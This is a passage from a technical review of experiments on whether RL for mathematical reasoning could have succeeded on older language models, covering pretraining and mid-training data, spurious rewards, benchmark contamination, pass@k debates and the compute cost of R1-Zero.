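RL failed in the second setting when that setting was absent from pretraining or made up 0.1 percent of it. At 1 percent, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. An answer counted only if all its steps were right, so lucky guesses did not inflate the results. The models had never seen a long solution in the second setting, but they had learned its basic vocabulary there and long solutions elsewhere, and RL combined the two.

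The 1 percent figure can't be applied directly to GPT-3, because the pretraining total stayed at 10 billion tokens, so the share and the absolute amount rose together. If the amount matters, the threshold is between 10 and 100 million tokens, or 0.003 to 0.03 percent of GPT-3's training tokens. If the share matters, GPT-3 would have needed between 0.3 and 3 billion tokens on each topic. Ordinary arithmetic may well have met both thresholds in 2020, while the special tricks of competition mathematics could have met only the first.

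The difficulty of the RL problems also mattered. Models that had seen up to 10 operations in pretraining gained most from RL on problems with 11 to 14, which they could occasionally solve. Training on these problems raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the models almost never solved, did not produce such gains.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) showed that a model can have every elementary skill and still gain nothing from RL. Qu trained three small models to do two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, and the second adds three to the leading digit and drops any carry. Starting from 48213, the first operation gives 82134 and the second then gives 12134. All three models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that required two to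 four operations in a row, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

Qu then fine-tuned copies of the models on 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations and gave every copy the same RL. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL, in percent.

| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 75.1 → 98.8 |
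| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 98.9 |

Gemma's result in the first column is odd. Qu later found in the training logs that, before RL began, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training questions at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to improve it. Two models that both score zero on a test can therefore respond to RL in opposite ways.

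A hundred examples is very few, but this is a toy task with two operations. Competition mathematics requires many skills in many combinations, and nobody has a list of them.

In chess, Shen and colleagues found that RL sometimes raised a correct move on a hard puzzle from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three. RL also strengthened some wrong moves that the model already preferred, and this became more common as the puzzles got harder.

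### More parameters or different text

Bansal and colleagues tested separately how model size and pretraining text affect the gains from RL on MATH. They pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on the original 50 billion tokens, and one with 1 billion parameters on the same text plus 10 billion tokens heavy in mathematics. The larger model scored higher before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the original model. The smaller model gained substantially more from RL, although its pretraining took less than a third as much computation as the larger model's.

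However, the extra text closely resembled the test, with more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems. The result suggests that relevant text matters more than size, but it may not extend to mathematical text in general.

The chess models provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the fit by Shen and colleagues, how fast models improved during RL depended more on the number of pretraining tokens than on parameter count. Larger models still did somewhat better for the same number of tokens, and they reached a lower loss, which raised their final score.

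In *OctoThinker*, a study of mid-training, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama models in three sizes on another 200 billion tokens each, mostly mathematical web pages. The scores below, in percent, were measured before any RL. MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Llama model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, after mid-training | MATH500, original | MATH500, after mid-training |
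|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.7 | 30.9 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| 3 billion | 30.5 | 56.0 | 7.4 | 22.4 |
| 8 billion | 55.1 | 71.3 | 20.8 | 34.4 |

After training on the extra text, the 1-billion model outscored the original 3-billion model on both tests, and the 3-billion model outscored the original 8-billion model.

Mid-training can also greatly affect how well a model performs after RL. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) applied the same RL to two versions of OLMo2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The version with a shortened mid-training of 0.84 billion tokens reached 37.4 percent on GSM8K, while the released version, with full mid-training, reached 59.3 percent. We can't tell from these scores how much of the 22-point difference existed before RL, but none of it came from model size, which was the same for both versions.

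The quality of the text also mattered, but ordinary tests didn't detect it well. In shorter trials with 20 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues compared two collections of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus. The resulting base models differed only slightly, but RL improved the MegaMath-Web-Pro model a lot and the FineMath-4plus model hardly at all. Similarly, models with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training performed about equally before RL, but the one with 100 billion did better afterward. A lab that judged its base models by benchmark scores could therefore have failed to notice whether it was making them much more suitable for RL.

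### Teaching Llama to check its work

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) bears on what a model learns from relevant text. The study used two 3-billion-parameter models released in September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.2. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

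Both models started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30. Qwen's answers grew longer and often included checking a result or abandoning an approach that was not working. Llama's rarely included either. The team suspected that Llama improved less because it lacked these habits, along with setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

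To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, then repeated the RL. Llama now matched Qwen. Several variations helped to identify the cause:

- Solutions that displayed the habits but ended in a wrong answer worked just as well as correct ones.
- Empty chains of thought, or chains of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, left Llama at 30 to 35 percent.
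- Sets that included backtracking, alone or with one other habit, also led to large improvements.

This is good evidence that the habits themselves made the difference, at least for Countdown. Correct examples could have taught Llama to play the game better, but wrong ones presumably could not. The empty chains rule out the possibility that Llama merely needed practice writing longer answers.

Greater size would not have easily supplied these habits. Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters showed them more often than the small Llama but less often than the small Qwen, and it still rarely backtracked. Recent training text was not enough by itself either, since the two small models were released in the same month.

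The priming examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the four habits and others that contained almost none, and had a language model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format. Each set had only 8.3 million tokens. Llama again matched Qwen in RL after continued pretraining on the first set but improved little after the second, so the rewriting alone cannot explain the gain.

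Wang and colleagues saw the same split between Llama and Qwen on problems from MATH. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer during RL, while Llama tended to state an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. To change this, the team followed the 200 billion tokens of mid-training with another 20 billion that included long chains of thought with checking and backtracking. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter Llama performed about as well as Qwen. Versions trained on short solutions, or on a mix of short and long ones, came close.

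In the trials, the long examples caused sudden drops in accuracy and runaway answer lengths during RL. The team stabilized training by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 4,096 and finally 8,192 tokens. Someone who had found the right text in 2023 might still have seen their RL run collapse.

A model can also learn to use the language of checking without learning to check. Wang and Chen found that when the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 wrote "Let's recheck" in a GSM8K solution, it reached the right answer only 5.6 percent of the time. Phrases like this were common in its pretraining text. Further training on passages that contained them made the model write "Let's recheck" almost four times as often, but the share of those solutions that reached the right answer rose only to 6.3 percent.

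The two findings are compatible if checking helps only when a model can tell whether its answer is right. In Countdown, the model can compare its result with the target. A word problem has no such target, so a weak model that rechecks its work may not find its mistakes. For competition mathematics, training on a few million tokens that demonstrate good reasoning habits would probably not have been enough without better mathematical knowledge.

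Missing knowledge was easier to supply. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never reached a correct answer when its output contained "the inverse of A", a matrix operation. After training on text about such operations, it answered correctly about half the time.

### Could the text have existed in 2022?

Most of these experiments relied on later models to write, rewrite or select the text.

| Experiment | Added text | Origin |
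|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, priming | A small set of Countdown solutions | Written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Gandhi and colleagues, continued pretraining | 8.3 million tokens | Web pages that Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters selected and rewrote |
| Wang and colleagues, main stage | 200 billion tokens | Mostly web pages that Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters cleaned up |
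| Wang and colleagues, final stage with long chains | 20 billion tokens | 30 percent long chains of thought, largely from DeepSeek's models |
| Wang and Chen | 35 million tokens | Existing pretraining text, selected by exact phrases |

Nobody could have run the main *OctoThinker* experiment in 2022, because it used 220 billion tokens, almost three quarters of the number used to train GPT-3, and other models had edited or written most of them.

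People could, however, have written the data for the smaller interventions, which used a few hundred or a few thousand solutions that included false starts. Since wrong answers worked as well as right ones, the writers wouldn't have needed to be good at the game. The 8.3 million tokens are roughly six million words, which is a lot of writing, but OpenAI paid for a great deal of human labelling in its work on process rewards.

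Gandhi and colleagues sampled 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web text and found that checking and backtracking were rare. They knew to look for these habits because they had seen RL succeed with one model and fail with another. Researchers in 2022 had no such reason to look, because no long RL run had yet suggested that untidy solutions, with checks and backtracking, might be more useful than tidy ones.

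Wang and Chen came closest to testing whether a team could find the missing text without this hindsight. Their method takes phrases that often appear in a model's failed answers, searches the pretraining text for passages containing them, trains the model on those passages, and then repeats the RL. The method requires no theory of what the model lacks, and searching for exact phrases was easy in 2022.

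Adding the targeted passages before the shortened mid-training improved OLMo2's final score on GSM8K only slightly. The score averaged 38.2 percent over three runs, compared with 37.4 without extra text and 36.2 with other text from the same collections. Scores varied by about one point between runs. The targeted passages beat the other text in 10 of 11 settings, so the effect is probably real, but it is far smaller than the 22-point gap between the two versions of OLMo2.

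Scale is the other reason for caution. The largest language model these teams pretrained from scratch had 4 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's had 671 billion. Most of the tests were also much easier than AIME. Before RL, even the mid-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama solved at most 12 percent of the competition problems in OlympiadBench. Better text could plausibly have brought the gains on grade-school mathematics years earlier, but these experiments don't show how large a model must be for the same text to lead to anything like o1.

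## Tests on released models: would older ones have gained?

Another way to test whether RL could have worked earlier is to apply recent training methods to older released models, some of which are much larger than those in the controlled experiments. But models from 2023 and 2025 differ in size, training text and much else, and companies rarely publish the text. The tests suggest that models from 2023 could have gained a lot on grade-school problems but almost nothing on AIME, and that training text explains more of this than size does.

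### DeepSeek's failures with small models

DeepSeek first tried RL on small models, one with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Neither model made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. RL did produce large gains on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek concluded that the success of RL depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

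Another experiment in the same supplement complicates that conclusion. DeepSeek applied about 10,000 RL updates to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. DeepSeek chose it because its training text could not have contained the output of reasoning models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | – |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 7.9 | 4.6 |
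| Qwen2-Math-7B after DeepSeek's RL | 22.3 | 18.1 |

The 2025 exam took place after Alibaba had released the model, so leaked problems cannot explain the 18.1 percent.

A minimum size between 16 and 32 billion parameters therefore can't fully explain why DeepSeek's small models failed. The most obvious advantage of Qwen2-Math-7B over an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model is its specialised training in mathematics. But DeepSeek did not name those models or say how long it trained them, and its RL set-up may have improved in the meantime.

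Size still seems to help. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME after a similar number of updates, although it was also newer and trained on different text.

Small models can hold far more skill than they gained from RL. DeepSeek fine-tuned several on 800,000 samples that it had generated with R1, a technique called distillation. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then scored 50.4 percent on the 2024 AIME, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. So 8 billion parameters are enough to solve half of the exam, and the difficulty at this size is discovering the skill through RL. Distillation couldn't have produced the gains earlier, because it needs a strong reasoning model as a teacher.

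### Models from 2023

Qwen2-Math-7B moves the date back by only a month. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) went further in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and gave ten base models nearly the same simple training. They used GRPO, about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, and a check of the final answer. Training failed when the problems were too hard, so they matched the difficulty to each model. The table shows percent accuracy before and after RL for seven of the ten models. The AIME scores average 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems from 2024.

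| Base model | Year | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 2024 | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2024 | 55.7 → 74.4 | 29.6 → 59.0 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2024 | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 4.5 → 27.2 |
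| Mistral Small 24B | 2025 | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |

Mistral 7B, the oldest model here, more than tripled its GSM8K score, to 75.0 percent. PaLM, a model 77 times larger, had reached 56.9 percent in 2022 with worked examples in its prompt. On AIME, however, Mistral 7B got none of its 960 attempts right before RL and about two right afterwards. Many of its answers ran into the length limit, and the longer ones were "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish". This resembles what DeepSeek saw in its own small models.

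The AIME column also shows that a model's starting score is a poor predictor of how much RL can improve it. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are about the same size and both started near zero, but only Qwen improved. Their starting scores on MATH500, 64.6 percent for Qwen and 13.6 percent for Llama, would have predicted this better.

The improvements on GSM8K look bigger than they are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several RL papers for measuring gains from starting scores that were too low. They argued that RL should at least beat a prompt with a few solved examples, which requires no training. Zeng and colleagues put Llama 3.1 8B at 39.7 percent before RL, whereas a Llama base model of that size scored 55.1 in the mid-training experiments. DeepSeek-Math 7B ended at 78.5 percent, but DeepSeek's own version reached 82.9 by fine-tuning on worked solutions, before any RL. Much of the gain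 on easy problems probably came from learning to answer in the expected form and to stop at the end. Raising a 2023 model to 75 percent was still useful, but fine-tuning might have done it too.

### An attempt before o1

Six months before o1, Havrilla, Du and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried RL on 2023 models in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, using both expert iteration and PPO.

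| Training | 7 billion, one answer | 7 billion, best of 96 | 13 billion, one answer | 13 billion, best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples in the prompt | 5 | 22 | 3 | 27 |
| PPO only | 32 | 50 | 41 | 83 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 41 | 72 | 48 | 84 |
| Fine-tuning, then expert iteration | 48 | 80 | 53 | 88 |

"Best of 96" is pass@96. RL alone helped, but less than fine-tuning on worked solutions, and adding RL to fine-tuning gained only 5 to 7 points. These results gave readers in March 2024 little reason to expect o1.

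Havrilla and colleagues blamed a lack of exploration. PPO reached its best score after only about 30,000 sampled answers. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for half the usual time could already solve 76 percent of the problems within 96 attempts, and PPO raised this to just 80 percent. They concluded that RL was not finding solutions beyond those a lightly fine-tuned model could already produce. Rewarding individual steps or using a learned reward model also brought little benefit.

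Their set-up left the models little room to explore, though. They sampled four answers per question, while DeepSeek sampled 16, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Training collapsed without a sizeable penalty for drifting from the starting model. The models that had not been fine-tuned often collapsed when sampling was more random, so the team kept sampling close to the most probable text. GSM8K problems are also too short to reward long reasoning. A year later, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, another small model from 2023, to reach 75 percent, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had reached 32 percent. Some of that gap probably came from better training, but we can't credit all of it to training because the models are different.

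The algorithm doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Expert iteration did about as well as PPO in these tests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues later compared six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, on the same Qwen2.5 base model and found only slight differences. DeepSeek had found much the same with carefully tuned PPO.

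### Old models with new text

If training text matters more than size, then of two models the same size, the one trained on better text should gain more from the same later training. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two Alibaba models, Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, which have the same architecture and 32 billion parameters each. The main difference is that Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. The team fine-tuned both models on the same 817 problems with long, carefully checked solutions.

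| Model after fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 32 billion parameters | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 57.1 | 94.8 |

Ye and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that pretraining supplies the knowledge and a few good examples are enough to bring it out. The gap is too big to be noise. But they selected the problems partly by testing Qwen2.5 models on them, and Qwen2.5 models wrote some of the solutions, so the examples may have suited Qwen2.5 better. The experiment also used fine-tuning, not RL. The older model made poor use of good demonstrations, which makes it doubtful that RL could have led it to such solutions by trial and error.

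The 817 examples could not have existed in 2022 either, because DeepSeek-R1 and models trained on its output helped write them. When Ye and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 100,000 ordinary solutions from an older collection, its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 16.5 to 6.5 percent.

The oldest model in any of these tests is GPT-2, from 2019. A later edition of *WizardMath* (2023), which also covers models from 2024, reports GPT-2's scores after fine-tuning and then after RL.

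| GPT-2 version | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, after RL | MATH, fine-tuned | MATH, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | 21.2 | 26.4 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| 0.3 billion | 30.6 | 38.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| 0.7 billion | 43.7 | 50.1 | 16.4 | 21.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 51.9 | 58.9 | 18.3 | 25.4 |

The smallest GPT-2 has about a sixtieth of the parameters of the fine-tuned GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues tested on GSM8K in 2021, but it matches that model's score. The largest GPT-2 scored 6.9 percent on MATH in 2021 and 25.4 percent in these tests. RL then added 5 to 8 points on GSM8K at every size, so even a 2019 model could benefit from it.

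The change was evidently in the fine-tuning data. Evol-Instruct, the technique behind *WizardMath*, uses a strong language model to write new training problems, so these GPT-2 models very probably learned from problems written by a much more recent model. Some of the new problems may also have resembled those in the test. The result is good evidence that small models from 2019 had the capacity for grade-school mathematics, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have taught it to them in 2019.

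### Solutions written by other models

The same doubt applies to newer base models, because the web has changed since 2022. DeepSeek collected only web pages and e-books for R1's base model, but found that they included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Other companies' training data probably includes such answers too. A base model from 2024 may respond well to RL partly because it was trained on thousands of step-by-step solutions that earlier models wrote for their users, and nobody could have collected those solutions in 2021.

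Alibaba went further and deliberately added synthetic text. Zeng and colleagues think this is why Qwen2.5 models already follow instructions and reconsider their answers before any RL. During RL, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions barely changed in how often they checked their work or backtracked. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found signs of the same "aha moment", in which a model stops to rethink its answer, in nearly every base model it examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero. So R1-Zero's base model already showed this habit, and RL made it much more common.

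This doesn't prove that the habit came from model-written text, since people also write "wait, that's wrong" on forums. A model can also learn to check its work during RL even if it rarely did so before. In Mistral Small 24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost 0 to about 50 percent of answers during RL.

Mistral 7B came out in 2023, after ChatGPT had been public for months, so its training data may have included model-written solutions. Its success on GSM8K therefore doesn't show that a model trained only on pre-2022 text would have done as well.

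### Gains from random rewards

Many RL experiments from 2025 used Qwen models, and some of the gains had little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual answer check with less and less sensible ones. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH500 before this training.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH500, in points |
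|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do better. For Llama and OLMo2, these false rewards mostly had no effect or lowered the score.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to an odd habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even though it has no way to run it. Before training it did this in 65 percent of its answers, which were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. After training with false rewards it wrote code in more than 90 percent of its answers. But this can't explain everything. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, moving from 65 to 90 percent code would have raised the overall score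 to

$$0.90 \times 60.9 + 0.10 \times 28.0 \approx 57.6,$$

a gain of about 8 points out of the 21.

In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping to explain how random rewards can strengthen a habit. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 90 percent and clipping limits each change to 20 percent of that value in either direction. The upper limit would be 108 percent, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase. The lower limit is 72 percent, and clipping stops decreases there. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally on average, but for such a token clipping restrains only the decreases, so common habits tend to become more common.

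In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
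| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", correctly completed the question, which was about powers equal to $2^{24}$, and solved it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH500 problems, which would be difficult unless it had already encountered them in training. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2.0 percent correctly.

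Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The researchers concluded that contamination had caused the gains from random rewards.

The completion test leaves little doubt that Qwen's training text included MATH500 problems. The arithmetic test is less conclusive, because being new is not the only way long calculations differ from competition problems, and the habits that random rewards strengthen may not help with them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open and adds a third possible explanation, the general strength of the base model. It cites work that found the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and saw gains outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation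 Trophies* (2026), two OLMo-2 checkpoints reacted differently to identical answers with random rewards. One of them also ended up with very different accuracy depending on whether a maths instruction accompanied a prompt of random tokens. Training with random rewards can evidently bring out abilities learned in pretraining, whether or not the model has memorised the test.

Lambert, also a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, calls contamination a substantial confounding variable in early RL research on Qwen models. A big gain for Qwen2.5 on MATH500 is therefore poor evidence that the same RL would have helped a model from 2022. Scores on newer problems are more trustworthy. On the 2025 AIME, random and other false rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 solved 75 percent of that exam, close to o1's 80, so contamination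 doesn't explain the success of reasoning models in general.

### New ability or better odds?

Random rewards raise the broader question of whether RL teaches a model anything or only makes it more likely to use what it already knows. Yue and colleagues tried to answer it with pass@k. They reasoned that if a base model never solves a problem in hundreds of attempts but the RL-trained version does, RL has added something.

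They found the opposite. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one science and mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

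A made-up example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving any problem. RL raises that chance to 90 percent on six in ten problems and lowers it to zero on the rest.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 54% |
| pass@128 | 99.9% | 60% |

Ordinary users would much prefer the trained model, although it can solve fewer problems in principle.

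One objection is that a model with enough attempts will guess the right answer. On AIME, 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to AIME problems it got right less than 5 percent of the time. In five of the six cases they could judge, at least one solution was sound. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests and is almost impossible to guess.

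*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) similarly found that GRPO amplifies existing abilities, while fine-tuning replaces old skills with new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model beat its base model however many attempts the models were given. They took this to mean that a teacher can add abilities that RL doesn't.

Zeng and colleagues tested Mistral Small 24B and reached a different conclusion. After RL, it beat its base model by 13 to 30 points on AIME and another competition, at every number of attempts up to 128. Its accuracy with one attempt was higher than the base model's with eight. This disagreement is surprising because Yue and colleagues had tested models from the same project, trained with the same recipe. The base models may explain some of it, since Qwen2.5 already checked its work and Mistral Small hardly did. That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues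 also saw the crossing with Llama 3.1 8B. The curves for Mistral Small might still cross beyond 128 attempts.

Llama 2 is another difficult case for the view that RL adds nothing. PPO raised the 13-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score with 96 attempts from 27 to 83 percent. But before PPO, the model scored lower than the smaller version when each gave one answer, which suggests that it had more trouble with the format than with the arithmetic. Light fine-tuning brought the model to about the same score as PPO, and Havrilla and colleagues did not regard the gain as a new ability.

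Whether RL can take a model past its base may depend largely on how long the model trains and on what. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger RL runs would eventually do so. In the controlled experiments on synthetic word problems, RL did extend what a small model could solve, provided that the training problems were slightly too hard for it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a direct reply to Yue and colleagues, argues that training on a graded series of problems can also extend what a model can solve. Short runs probably mainly make a model more reliable on problems its base can already sometimes solve, while longer or better-planned runs can sometimes extend the range of problems it can solve.

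### What this implies for an earlier date

If RL only makes a base model more likely to give correct answers it can already produce, then the model's pass@k at a large k is roughly the most that RL could have achieved with it. For grade-school problems this limit was already high in 2021. Havrilla and colleagues list the GPT-3 results of Cobbe and colleagues next to their own. The small GPT-3, fine-tuned on human solutions, solved about 20 percent of GSM8K with one answer and 71 percent with about a hundred. Two years later, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved twice as many problems with one answer, 41 percent, but hardly any more with about a hundred, 72 percent. Some correct answers come from bad reasoning, so 71 percent slightly overstates the limit, but RL clearly had a lot of room to improve single-answer accuracy in 2021.

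The limit for competition problems in 2023 is harder to determine. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on 7,500 examples. It solved 49.5 percent of GSM8K and 7.9 percent of MATH with one answer per problem, and 97.7 and 72.0 percent when a problem counted as solved if any of 256 answers was correct. They argued that the model already had the ability but used it unreliably. More fine-tuning data mostly raised the one-answer scores, to 82.6 and 40.6 percent, while the 256-answer scores levelled off.

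That would have left a lot of room for RL. But the single-answer scores match those of the version trained on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo, so the model may have got some of its ability from GPT-4 Turbo. MATH answers are also often small numbers, which makes lucky guesses common in 256 attempts. AIME is harder than MATH, and Mistral 7B's 960 failures there leave RL almost nothing to amplify, at least with the prompt and sampling that Zeng and colleagues used.

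On this view, the timing of the gains depended on the base model. RL could have made models reliable at grade-school mathematics by 2021 or 2022, and perhaps somewhat better at MATH by 2023, but o1's results on AIME were not possible until base models could occasionally solve such problems.

If long RL runs can add ability, they could have raised an older model's limit. The length of the runs and the choice of problems would then have held the field back, and a determined lab might have taken a model from 2022 or 2023 well beyond grade-school mathematics. Mistral 7B's collapse into gibberish is only weak evidence against this, since its training was much shorter than R1-Zero's and contained no AIME-like problems.

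A long training run on an old model would help decide between these views. None of these studies gave a base model from 2020 to 2022 the kind of training R1-Zero received. The weights of GPT-3 and PaLM never became public, but GPT-J and the smaller OPT models are still available, and their training text is older than ChatGPT. Researchers could train them on problems that range from very easy to hard and see where they stop improving. A failure would be weak evidence about the much larger models that only a few companies had.

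## Compute, cost and engineering

A long RL run on a large base model between 2020 and 2022 would have needed chips, money and software as well as a promising model. The chips existed, and on the V100s that trained GPT-3, a run like R1-Zero's would have taken roughly a tenth to a quarter of the chip time of GPT-3's pretraining. The software was less ready, and some common settings could make a sound method seem to fail.

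### The bill for R1-Zero

DeepSeek published its training costs in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip. DeepSeek calculated the costs assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
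| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The base model cost about $6 million on top of this, as Scientific American pointed out. The table also leaves out a pilot with a 30-billion-parameter model, the failed attempts with small models, the experiments with process rewards and tree search, and salaries. Epoch AI warns that such research costs might be far greater than the cost of the main run.

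The earlier outside estimate of about $1 million for R1's RL was too high. It assumed some 2 trillion generated tokens and $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations (single additions or multiplications). But the settings in *DeepSeek-R1* put a ceiling on R1-Zero's tokens. The run made 8,200 updates with answers of at most 32,768 tokens and 2,200 more with answers of at most 65,536, always with 512 answers per update:

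$$512 \times (8{,}200 \times 32{,}768 + 2{,}200 \times 65{,}536) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{11}.$$

So even if every answer had reached the length limit, R1-Zero would have generated 0.21 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the estimate. R1's own RL added to that total, but it used less than half as much chip time as R1-Zero. The estimate also requires more operations than the chips could have performed. At peak 16-bit speed, 147,000 H800-hours supply only $5.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and real training runs are much slower than that.

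### The same run on older chips

The number of V100-hours equal to one H800-hour depends on the work. Updating a model's parameters is mostly limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. In sampling, the chip reads many stored numbers for each new token and does fairly little arithmetic with them, so reading from memory becomes the main bottleneck, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). RL involves both kinds of work, so its conversion rate should lie between the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds and the ratio of their memory speeds.

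The V100 figures below come from NVIDIA (2019) and the A100 figures from a later NVIDIA datasheet. The H100 figures in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* also apply to the H800 here, because the two chips differ in speed only in 64-bit arithmetic and in the links between chips, and this conversion uses neither.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | R1-Zero in chip-hours, by arithmetic | R1-Zero in chip-hours, by bandwidth |
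|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 | 3,350 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 2,039 | 320,000 | 170,000 |
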